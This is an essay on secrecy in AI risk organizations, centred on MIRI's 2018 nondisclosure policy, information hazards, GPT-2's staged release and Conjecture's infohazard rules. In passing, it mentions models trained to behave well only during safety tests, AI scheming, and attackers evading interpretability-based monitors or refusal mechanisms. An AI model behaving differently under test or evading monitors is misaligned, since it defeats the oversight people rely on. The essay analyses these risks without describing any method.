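# Secrecy in AI risk organizations and what it does to outside scrutiny

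## What outside scrutiny needs, and what can be kept secret

Some organizations that warn of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) do not publish all of their work. They may hold back research findings, the reasoning behind a forecast, or the records behind a warning. Outsiders then have to decide how far to believe claims they cannot inspect.

The best-known case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, he realized within a few years that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem, working for some years on its mathematics. In 2018 it made most of its research "nondisclosed by default", so results stay internal unless someone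 explicitly decides to release them. Around 2020 its leaders lost confidence that the research would succeed in time. MIRI now tries to persuade the public and governments that AI development should stop. In May 2026 it still held that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI, 2026).

MIRI worked on AI alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines this as the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even when someone attacks the system or conditions differ from those of its training. Success means that certain failures never happen, which is hard to show. Nobody can run a decisive test if the failure might be irreversible, and Navaie points out that alignment has no base rates like those aviation engineers use.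 Outsiders therefore cannot judge alignment research by its track record, and without years of training they cannot judge it by its content either.

Experts, too, often rely on work they cannot fully check. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that no single participant in a large physics experiment fully understands the evidence for the result, so all of them take some of their colleagues' work on trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025) describes the general puzzle. Suppose Anna knows something because she has the evidence, and Ben believes it because Anna told him. On a strict view, which the entry associates with Locke and Hume, Ben does not know it unless he has further evidence that Anna is reliable. Outside scrutiny, the checking of a claim by people who do not answer to whoever made it, can supply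 that evidence. If competent strangers have looked for Anna's mistakes and she has answered them, Ben has some reason to trust her even though he cannot follow the argument himself.

### How publication makes checking possible

Publication is only the first step in checking a claim. The claimant puts the claim and its support into a form others can read, and people with the competence and motivation to find faults examine it. The claimant then answers them, and someone corrects the record where the critics were right. A lay reader who can't follow the technical argument can often still see whether the claimant answered a serious objection.

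METR, which measures what AI systems can do, went through most of this with a March 2025 paper. The paper introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *How to game the METR plot*, a critic found that only 14 of the tasks behind the chart fell between one and four hours, the range where the best systems of 2025 scored. The critic could count them because METR had published data on every task, and gave METR credit for it. Another outsider refitted the public data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and a statistician who does some work with METR replied that the outsider was right on one point of method. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a response by one of the paper's main authors, who stood by the core results but agreed that many people overstate their precision.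 Two months later METR (2026) reported that a penalty term had mistakenly flattened its fitted curves, and that removing it lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%. The same post gave results from about ten other ways of fitting the data, including one that an outside analyst, Gus Hamilton, had already tried. For the strongest system then on the chart, reasonable choices changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

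Critics could scrutinize METR's work without seeing all of it. About 85% of its tasks are private, presumably because a test loses its value once developers can train on the answers. The critics needed to know how many tasks there were and how long each took, and they had that information.

The classic account of why scientists expect such openness of one another is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), by the American sociologist Robert Merton. It describes four norms, two of which matter most for secrecy. One, which Merton called "communism" in the sense of common ownership, is that findings belong to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. The other, organized skepticism, is the practice of suspending judgment and examining every belief by evidence and logic, even beliefs that are respected elsewhere. Sharing results gives skeptics something to examine.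 Merton thought scientists rarely cheated because fellow experts policed them closely, and he saw no satisfactory evidence that they were unusually honest people. Where that control fails, he expected people to abuse expert authority, because lay people often cannot tell a false claim to it from a genuine one.

Merton also held that a good or harmless motive does not excuse silence. His example was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist who kept important discoveries to himself, apparently out of modesty. People admired his genius but still disapproved of him. Merton did not discuss in that passage scientists who keep quiet because a discovery is dangerous, which is the exception MIRI claims.

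Merton's norms concern how scientists ought to behave. The philosopher Helen Longino asks what a community has to provide before criticism can do its work. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, names four conditions, which the encyclopedia entry also explains:

- Venues: there are recognized places, such as journals and conferences, where critics can raise objections.
- Uptake: the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
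- Public standards: anyone can find out by what standards the community judges work, and can criticize the standards too.
- Tempered equality of intellectual authority: every perspective starts with some capacity to contribute, and people lose standing by failing to engage with criticism or respond to it.

An organization that reviews its own unpublished work can meet some of these conditions internally. It can hold seminars, write down its standards and revise its views. But by Longino's argument, it would still lack critics who do not share its assumptions. Data alone do not determine which hypothesis is right, so researchers also rely on background assumptions, most of them unstated. Criticism from colleagues exposes an assumption that one person holds and the others do not. An assumption that everyone in the group holds will survive any number of internal seminars, and may look stronger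 as a result. Longino's remedy is openness to critics from other communities. This is a fair worry for a small institute that recruits for similarity. In MIRI's 2018 account of its new research, Nate Soares wrote that the institute no longer demanded an extremely close fit in "research taste", but that it still wanted people who were fairly close.

Outsiders don't check everything that is published. Researchers seldom try to replicate one another's results, according to work cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and contradicted findings stay in the literature. Andrew Wakefield openly published his claim of a link between a vaccine and autism in 1998, and by the encyclopedia's account no one debunked it for twelve years. Alignment research also seems to get little checking. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside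 audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, he did the coding alone, and a paper can hardly cite a replication that comes after it, so the count probably misses some checking. Still, it suggests that secret research should be compared with published research as it is, where outsiders check only some of the work, and not with an ideal in which they check all of it.

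### What an organization can withhold

"Secrecy" is a loose word for several different omissions, and each takes away a different check.

Research results, such as theorems, methods, code and experimental findings, are the most obvious case. If an organization keeps them secret, nobody else can reproduce them, build on them, or even tell whether they exist. How much this should concern outsiders depends on what the organization asks for. A group that withholds a theorem and asks for nothing may slow the field down, but it misleads no one. Outsiders should be concerned when a group asks for money, trust or legislation based on work that nobody else has seen.

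The reasons for a conclusion are usually much easier to share. Outsiders can test an argument by thinking it through, without a laboratory. If an organization announces that disaster is likely without saying why, critics can evaluate only its reputation. An organization can also withhold only some of its reasons. Soares warned readers that he was conveying what he believed about the 2018 rule "but not necessarily why", but he then gave many of his reasons.

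A risk claim also rests on evidence, such as test results and internal logs. A reader who has the reasons but not the evidence knows only that the conclusion follows if the tests came out as described. That is still useful, since many bad arguments fail before anybody gets to the data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, draws a parallel with ordinary science, where withholding a codebase prevents others from reproducing a result. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also separates reasons from evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one concerned whether an AI system is able to scheme, meaning to pursue goals covertly against its developers' wishes. The reviewers advise developers to publish the argument's structure, assumptions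 and limitations, and at least part of the evidence. Where a developer must withhold something, such as the layout of its internal infrastructure, they want it to state that further evidence exists and what part that evidence plays.

Records of incidents and failures are the easiest thing to hide, because outsiders mostly do not know they exist. They include accidents, near misses, failed experiments, abandoned lines of research and wrong forecasts. A reader can notice that a proof is missing, but leaving out failures makes a record look clean, which is the kind of sign lay readers rely on. If METR had corrected its figures without disclosing its statistical error, most of the people who cite its chart would not have known about the error.

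The same organization can be closed about one of these and open about another. MIRI kept much of its later alignment research private, but it campaigns publicly against superintelligence, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) sets out the terms that MIRI's governance team wants states to adopt. Anyone can argue with that proposal without having seen MIRI's unpublished research. Calling MIRI "secretive" is therefore not very informative without saying what it is secretive about.

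### Why organizations stay silent

One reason to keep information secret is to prevent harm. Some true information is dangerous to spread, and people who work on AI risk call it an information hazard, or infohazard.

Another motive for secrecy is to gain an advantage over rivals, commercial or otherwise. Merton noted that patents and private ownership of technology conflict with the norm of sharing, and he quoted an 1897 American court ruling that allowed an inventor to withhold an invention from the public. Academic and nonprofit researchers also keep secrets to get ahead of rivals. Later sociologists paired Merton's norm with a "counter-norm" of secrecy. *Counter Norms*, a set of lecture notes by Mallick, describes it as scientists guarding their newest findings so that they can be the first to publish, patent or apply them.

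People also keep quiet because an audience might distract or embarrass them. Soares compared MIRI's position to that of start-up founders who find it easier to concentrate in "stealth mode", before anyone knows what they are making. Some theory supports him. In mathematical models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers who hear from only two neighbours are more likely to settle on the right hypothesis than researchers who all hear from one another. Full communication can lead everybody to drop a good idea too early. But Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner found in 2017 that this effect vanishes when the community is larger or when one hypothesis is clearly better than the other. The models also don't show that isolation helps, since every researcher still has two neighbours. A researcher whose project is going badly may not know whether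 they want secrecy to concentrate or to avoid embarrassment.

Outsiders can learn little from the silence itself. Suppose a small institute announces in a short notice that its researchers have found a way to train an AI system to behave well in safety tests and badly afterwards. They conclude that current tests are close to worthless, and they will not publish the method.

An institute may announce that it has found a way to slip a dangerous product past a regulator, but decline to publish the method. The method may work on any large system and take an afternoon, so that publishing it would help anyone who wants to deceive a regulator. The institute may be about to sell a service that detects the trick, and not want competitors. Or the effect may have appeared in 4 of 60 training runs, a colleague may have failed to repeat it, and the director may not want to discuss that in public. The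 notice would be worded identically in each case, and the institute has withheld the facts that would distinguish them. Asking the director may not help much, since a director with a weak result and a real fear of misuse can sincerely report the fear.

The motives can also be present together, and a good motive does not make the work sound. The method may be as dangerous as the institute believes while its conclusion about safety tests is false. Readers of such a notice therefore have to ask when withholding is justified caution and when it is a way to avoid being checked, without being able to see the motive.

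## The argument that publishing research can do harm

Most people accept a few exceptions to the rule that knowledge should circulate, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent, and the case for withholding AI research extends these exceptions. Much of its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which lists ways that spreading true information can cause harm. The paper does not try to establish how often this happens or how the harms compare with the benefits, so anyone who cites it in favour of secrecy still has to weigh the two.

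Five of his types bear on AI research:

- Data hazard: specific data create the risk. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. The nearest thing in AI is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough hardware can run.
- Idea hazard: a general idea creates the risk without the details, because a capable developer can work those out. Sometimes it is enough to show that a thing is possible.
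- Attention hazard: the information is already public, but drawing attention to it tells people where to look.
- Template hazard: people copy an example, such as the way a successful firm organizes its work.
- Development hazard: progress in a field gives people new powers, and these have bad consequences even if no particular enemy exists yet. Bostrom's main case is the physics that led to the atomic bomb, and he names artificial intelligence among the fields that might produce something comparable.

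Each of these hazards requires a different kind of secrecy. Cutting the numbers out of a paper reduces a data hazard but not an idea hazard. With an attention hazard, even announcing that something is secret can do harm. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable, and he recalls that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by his account, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An organization that sincerely fears an attention hazard will therefore say little about why it is withholding information.

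### Capability spillover

AI safety researchers mostly worry about a development hazard called capability spillover, the use of safety research to make AI systems more powerful and not only safer. They fear that their work will speed up the arrival of the systems they are trying to make safe, which was one of MIRI's reasons for its 2018 rule. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped companies turn raw text predictors into chatbots they could sell.

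Spillover alone doesn't show that a result should stay secret, since most good research is useful to several kinds of people. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more. Bostrom has called the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones differential technological development. A result that brings safety methods forward by a year and dangerous AI forward by a month is worth publishing, but one that brings both forward by a year adds no time between them.

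The 2011 paper contains the same argument, applied to weapons. A country far ahead in weapons may be able to keep only about one generation of them secret from its rivals. If it invents new generations faster, its lead stays the same and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. A small safety group whose discoveries leak to AI companies could be in a similar position.

This argument is hard to apply to safety research because a safety method protects nobody until AI developers use it. A group that does not build the most capable systems itself has to share its results with the developers who do, and they are also the people best able to put those results to other uses. It can tell a few of them in confidence and hope they keep to the agreement. If it tells nobody, it prevents the benefit as well as the harm.

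### A sum for one publication

A simple sum shows how the weighing works. Every number in it is illustrative, and nobody has measured such quantities.

A group with a new result must decide whether to publish it. It estimates a 0.3 probability that publishing will bring safety work forward by three months, an expected gain of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 months. It also estimates a 0.1 probability that publishing will bring dangerous AI forward by six months, an expected loss of 0.6 months. Half of that loss would have happened anyway, because others would have found the result, so publication accounts for 0.3 months of harm. The balance is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 months, so the group should publish. But if the probability of hastening dangerous AI is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the harm rises to 0.9 months and the balance falls to zero.

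Few people could reliably tell 0.1 from 0.3 for a result that nobody has used yet. The calculation also treats bringing the danger forward by a month as being as bad as bringing safety work forward by a month is good. For someone who gives the danger three times as much weight, the balance is zero even at 0.1.

The allowance for what would have happened anyway also needs care. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for deciding whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They count the chance that people outside the scientific community would discover the knowledge independently, but would leave out the chance that another researcher will publish it. If every researcher justifies publishing by expecting others to do so, all of them publish something they would have agreed to hold back. In the sum above, if the allowance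 consists entirely of publication by other researchers, it should be removed. The harm is then 0.6 months and the balance +0.3.

The sum also leaves out one of the main reasons for publishing: readers find mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that the result contains a serious error the group has missed. If the group publishes, an outsider finds the error half the time, and the correction saves other researchers six months of work built on it. That adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.6 months, as much as the original balance. The table gives the balance in months for three estimates of the danger.

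| Probability that publishing hastens dangerous AI | Original sum | With errors found | With errors found, and no allowance for "anyway" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 | −1.5 |

The new term for outside scrutiny gives only limited support to the case for openness. Navaie found few signs that anyone independently checks published alignment papers. If the chance that an outsider finds the error is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the term shrinks to 0.12 months and hardly affects the decision. The value of scrutiny depends on whether competent outsiders will read the work closely.

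### Attackers, defenders and interpretability

Much of the debate about publishing concerns deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether an adequate defence exists. In computer security, disclosing a flaw often favours the defenders, because the program's maker can usually write a correction and send it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe show that the debate within AI had borrowed this conclusion, and they argue that AI researchers cannot assume it holds in their own field. If a paper makes it easier to write convincing fraudulent letters, for example, nobody can send the recipients an update that makes them harder to fool.

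The framework fits spillover less well, because a company that uses a safety result to build a stronger system may not intend any harm and may also be the company that most needs the result.

Two works apply the misuse argument to interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives two examples. A published analysis of how a model refuses dangerous requests may help an attacker get around the refusals. A developer may also monitor a model by watching for particular internal features, patterns in the model's activity that correspond to something people can recognize. Attackers who know which features those are can construct inputs that do not activate them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that people could use interpretability tools to make models better at deception or to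 remove their safety mechanisms.

The survey advises researchers to weigh the harm and, where warranted, not to publish detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour. It also says the risk does not justify restricting interpretability research itself. These positions are hard to separate in practice because safety-critical behaviours are the ones most worth understanding, so an exception for them could cover a large part of the field. Withholding research can also harm defenders. Outsiders cannot test a monitor without knowing how it works, so its developer may keep relying on it after an attacker has privately found a way round it.

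*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a different worry, that people will deliberately misuse alignment methods, which make models behave well. The paper nevertheless rejects a halt to alignment research. It cites reported suicides that it attributes to missing or faulty alignment, the help that unguarded models could give criminals and terrorists, and the higher stakes as AI systems act with less human oversight. These are good reasons to continue the research, but they do not settle whether to publish it, since an organization can do research and keep it to itself. Secrecy seems a poor remedy for this danger, though, because a censor who also develops models can work on the methods in private, while the users subject to them would know less about them.

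### When several people hold the same secret

So far the decision has belonged to a single group, but often several people or groups have the same information and any of them can release it. Suppose five people have the same piece of information, which would do harm if released. All five want the common good, but each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging that release is a good idea. The probability that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the information gets out about 67% of the time.

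*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models how a harmful action becomes more likely when several people can each take it alone. Each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error, and each acts if their estimate is positive. Even if nobody is selfish or biased, the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether the action happens. If the action does harm equal to one standard deviation of the errors, four people are enough for a chance of about 50% that someone will act. The paper cites the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the risk of a German bomb outweighed the danger and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project.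 He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

The bias also runs the other way. Requiring unanimous consent stops any one member of a group from releasing an item alone, but it leaves the decision to the most pessimistic member. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse. Suppose five people must all agree before a group releases an item, the item is harmless, and each person independently approves it with probability 0.8. All five approve only 33% of the time, so the group suppresses the harmless item about two times in three.

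A majority vote does much better in both cases. With the same numbers, three or more of the five make the same mistake only about 6% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recommend such a vote as one way to follow their principle of conformity, that people should not act or block alone more often than the group's interest warrants. They admit that a vote is sometimes impossible, because the dispute may be over whether to tell the voters the information at all. People who cannot confer can still set a higher bar for acting. In one version of the model, a person who knows that one other person could act should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations of the errors before acting. With three others, the threshold rises to 1.0.

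These figures assume that people err independently. If the five share the same training and assumptions, they will tend to be wrong together. If they always made the same errors, the harmful item would get out 20% of the time under any voting rule, the same as if one person decided alone.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to the principle of conformity. It is not clear that the world would have gone better if people in the past had followed it, since mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed brought about much of what people now call progress. They reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that scholars used to be too deferential for other reasons, which may no longer hold in science. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* starts from their concession about the past.

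The case of Daniel Ellsberg in *The Unilateralist's Curse* seems harder to answer. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. An earlier version of the paper (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) put the problem more sharply. The people who might have valued the disclosure most, such as the American public, were in no position to make it. A vote among the staff of a secretive organization has the same defect, because it excludes outsiders who would gain from checking the work.

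### Two attempts at a procedure

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to act on these arguments. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them for fake news, impersonation or automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the process, which OpenAI called staged release. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. The full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, came out nine months after the announcement, though even that is tiny by present standards. Between releases, OpenAI monitored forums for signs of misuse and gave four outside research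 organizations access to study the model.

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2. People in some forums discussed misusing the model, but they showed limited technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May 2019. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the first announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI's warning about misuse itself created a small attention hazard. The researchers acknowledged that monitoring public forums would not reveal what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

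Meanwhile, students had reproduced the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that others could do so. OpenAI concluded that obscurity would no longer work as a release strategy, because it had already described the model and motivated people could replicate it.

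OpenAI may have found little misuse because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because the full model was harmless enough to release in February. We can't tell which from this episode, but outsiders could at least argue about it afterwards because OpenAI said what it was holding back, gave its reasons and eventually released everything. Staged release can also fail because the model leaks. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) the weights leaked 12 days later.

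Leahy went on to co-found Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, which published a much stricter procedure, its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, in July 2022. The policy covers information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and it expressly excludes facts that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture expected its alignment work to produce some such information. The policy's examples include code and techniques that train networks faster, as well as revealing that the company uses, or is merely interested in, a training method already in the literature. The last example is almost exactly what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

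Conjecture classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to specified groups. Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator", has access to everything. Anyone may ask to start a project as secret, and he has to justify a refusal. Conjecture explains why it limits access by calculating the odds of a leak. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 74% chance that nobody leaks. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%.

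Conjecture's policy makes secrecy much harder to relax than to impose. A project moves from secret to private only if all its members and the coordinator agree. To make it public, all its members must agree again, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Requiring unanimous consent suppresses harmless results. One reader commenting on the policy noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. If four members and a coordinator each independently approve a harmless project with probability 0.8, it passes the first step only about a third of the time. The outsiders Conjecture was considering included Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They could have caught errors that the staff missed, but they came from the same small community and might well have shared its assumptions.

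Other rules would make later checking difficult. Conjecture told staff to share secret and private information verbally by default and to keep it out of writing where possible. Ideally, people without a need to know would not even learn how many secret projects existed. If asked directly, staff were to admit that they followed a secrecy policy and explain why. Otherwise, the company advised them to avoid implying that hazardous information existed. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but an auditor who arrived years later would find few documents and no public list to compare them with. One reader asked for an update on the policy after six months and said that Conjecture might be unable to give one without leaking something.

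### Who judges the hazard

At Conjecture, the coordinator helps decide which information counts as hazardous, controls who learns it, and judges whether a leak was deliberate. If the coordinator is the suspect, a senior colleague takes over, and the company says it may bring in outside reviewers. The policy at least names the person responsible. In many organizations, the same people make these decisions informally, and outsiders cannot find out who they were.

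The most serious objection to the argument for withholding research is that whoever declares a hazard usually also judges whether the declaration is sound, and has an interest in the answer. Bostrom, who is sympathetic to the idea of hazards, notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argues that people who work with military secrets gain status and power from access to deeper secrets, and so unsurprisingly see publication as a danger. Bostrom adds that scholars also tend to think their own field deserves support, and suggests bringing less prejudiced outsiders into decisions about which research to promote.

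Even an organization that judges honestly gets uneven feedback on its mistakes. Outsiders can see the result and complain if it publishes something dangerous, but they do not know there is anything to complain about if it withholds something harmless. It therefore gets little correction for excessive caution and may come to overestimate its own judgment. In the illustrative calculation, an outsider cannot see whether the group had good grounds for using 0.3 rather than 0.1, or chose 0.3 because it preferred not to publish.

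*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral board for staged releases, which would take part of the decision away from the developer. Navaie proposes narrowing the dispute with a four-level disclosure ladder that separates openness about evidence from openness about capabilities. He points out that drug companies keep their synthesis routes private but still publish trial protocols, statistical plans and reports of adverse events. An alignment group could likewise publish how it tested a claim but remove the prompts or attack details that would help someone misuse the result. At another level of the ladder, the group announces that the material exists, explains why it is holding it back, and releases it later.

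Publishing a redacted paper answers most appeals to data hazards, where the danger lies in details that a group can cut out. It helps less with idea hazards, because a description of the tests may give the idea away. It does not help with a claimed attention hazard, because the group objects to announcing the work at all.

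## MIRI's 2018 rule and its reasons

MIRI announced its secrecy rule on 22 November 2018 in a post about its new research. The post is credited to Nate Soares, then executive director, but according to a footnote, several staff members wrote the text and he endorsed it. Under the rule, staff would usually release a result only if they expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the presumption in universities, where researchers publish unless they have a reason not to. At MIRI, even a harmless result would usually stay inside if it had no particular use.

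Soares did not say who would make these decisions, or whether one person could block a release. Conjecture's later policy named a coordinator and specified who had to agree, but the closest MIRI came was a footnote about its closed research retreats. Everyone there understood that ideas would not leave the room "except perhaps after some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. If MIRI applied that rule to the whole institute, releasing a result required something close to unanimous consent, which tends to suppress harmless results along with harmful ones.

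### What the rule covered and what stayed public

The rule applied to most of MIRI's work, but mainly affected a programme begun the year before, in which researchers were writing software to test their intuitions about how minds work. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of numbers by which nearly all modern AI systems learn. They wanted a method whose results people could understand and direct from the start. Soares named a few such themes and mentioned that the team wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, but said MIRI would not share the technical details anytime soon.

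MIRI's older mathematical research, called Agent Foundations, stayed partly public. In its review of 2018, MIRI (2019) listed dozens of posts and papers. The largest was "Embedded Agency", in which Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski ask how an agent can reason well about a world that contains the agent.

Garrabrant, who led this research, had also predicted how much progress the team would make in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest. When he later scored the published work, it fell short of his prediction in three areas and exceeded it in none. For research on how an agent can model a world larger than itself, he had predicted 3 and gave 1. MIRI explained that it had kept more of the year's research private than he expected, and asked readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It also stopped registering such predictions, because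 it could not easily foresee what it would disclose. The explanation is reasonable, but outsiders lost a useful check, because they could no longer tell whether a low score meant that the research had gone badly or that the good results were private.

Some researchers could negotiate exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in late 2019 after an internship at OpenAI, wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that his own research would remain public by default, and that MIRI had agreed this was a reasonable exception. He thought making AI safe would take a whole field working together, so the field had to share its research. He would still review his results for possible harm before publishing them.

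A commenter under his announcement read the rule more generously than its wording suggests. The commenter wrote that if everyone on a research programme thought the work should obviously be public, then it should be, without much bureaucracy. On this reading, the rule was meant to free researchers from pressure to decide too early, not to overrule their considered conclusions. The commenter also expected many people in machine learning, where publishing is rewarded, to call their work obviously safe when the evidence did not warrant it.

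### The five reasons

Soares gave five reasons for the rule, the first of which was haste. MIRI thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, was likely to cause a catastrophe, and the speed of recent progress alarmed many of its staff. Haste explains why MIRI cared so much about anything that might save its researchers time, but it does not by itself favour secrecy, since people who share their work can also move quickly.

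Another reason was that half-formed ideas are of little value to other people. MIRI called its work "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity. At ten he was confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By twenty he was not, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He compared MIRI's research at the time to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but recorded it in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell put it into a few equations. Soares had also met many people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose, and he concluded that they were not getting much from them.

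MIRI also expected its researchers to work faster if they did not have to write for outsiders or defend their intuitions to people who did not share them. Soares estimated that most research motivated by AGI safety already aimed to persuade people or build up the field, so he thought MIRI could do more good by working directly on the problem.

The fourth reason was the fear of capability spillover. The last was that researchers think more freely when they know their ideas will stay private. Soares wrote that many MIRI researchers, himself included, shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported that their brainstorming went further in closed rooms and at retreats. Before the rule, a researcher might worry about an idea's dangers before mentioning it to a colleague. The rule let researchers put off that worry until someone wanted to publish the idea.

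Only some of MIRI's reasons for not publishing concern hazard. Even if all its research had been safe, MIRI would still have had its haste, the low value of unfinished ideas and the effort of writing up results as reasons not to publish. The argument about freer thinking is partly about hazard, because secrecy speeds up researchers' work in this way only if they fear that their own ideas are dangerous. MIRI may therefore have left a result unpublished only because nobody had time to write it up. In that case outsiders could reasonably ask for rough notes, which would save time but would not make a hazardous result safer to release.

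### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares explained the fear of spillover by comparing two pieces of mathematics. Computers usually store numbers with limited precision, which causes small rounding errors. In interval arithmetic, the computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounds outwards so that the true answer always lies between them. If a number is between 2 and 3, for example, its square root to two decimal places is between 1.41 and 1.74. The bounds show how large the error can be, but they do not make any calculation faster. The inventor of interval arithmetic would therefore have made calculation safer without any risk of helping others build faster computers.

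Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like that, the institute should spread them as widely as possible so that the people building AI would adopt them.

Soares used probability theory as a contrasting example. It does not by itself enable anyone to write a program that recognizes cats in photographs, and a programmer can write one without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. If insights about alignment were like probability theory, they might help people build more powerful AI in ways that nobody could foresee when MIRI published them. In that case, Soares thought it much less clear that spreading them would do good.

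He considered both cases plausible and thought it very hard to tell in advance which one a given insight belonged to. He concluded that MIRI should be conservative about releasing information and accept delays that might be very long.

### The costs MIRI conceded

Soares also listed five ways in which the rule would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with them.
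- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors, remote scholars and researchers at other institutions.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting, so MIRI would have more trouble raising money.
- Keeping secrets would have social and logistical costs.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work to offset some of the harm to recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing other researchers down, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the rest in full. He also admitted that the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely it was that someone would waste effort rediscovering it.

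Soares admitted these drawbacks candidly, and donors did later have the difficulty he predicted. But he treated the loss of feedback mainly as a loss of help. Outsiders also catch mistakes and, as Longino argued, assumptions that members of a group share. Soares did not discuss how MIRI would catch these without them.

He explained that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the rule years earlier. By 2018 money was less of a constraint and MIRI no longer saw outreach as its particular strength, so the drawbacks had become bearable. MIRI therefore became more secretive when it depended less on convincing outsiders, and so had less reason to explain itself to them.

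### Testing the reasons

Soares seems to argue both that MIRI's ideas are of little use to today's engineers and that they might speed up AI development. It is hard to see how publishing an idea could be dangerous if nobody can use it.

He replies that an idea's uses are hard to foresee five or ten years ahead. This removes the contradiction, since an idea can be useless now and important later, as probability theory was. But it justifies less than MIRI needed, because the benefits are hard to foresee too. MIRI would need a reason to think its ideas would help the builders of AI more than they would help other safety researchers, and the difficulty of prediction is not such a reason.

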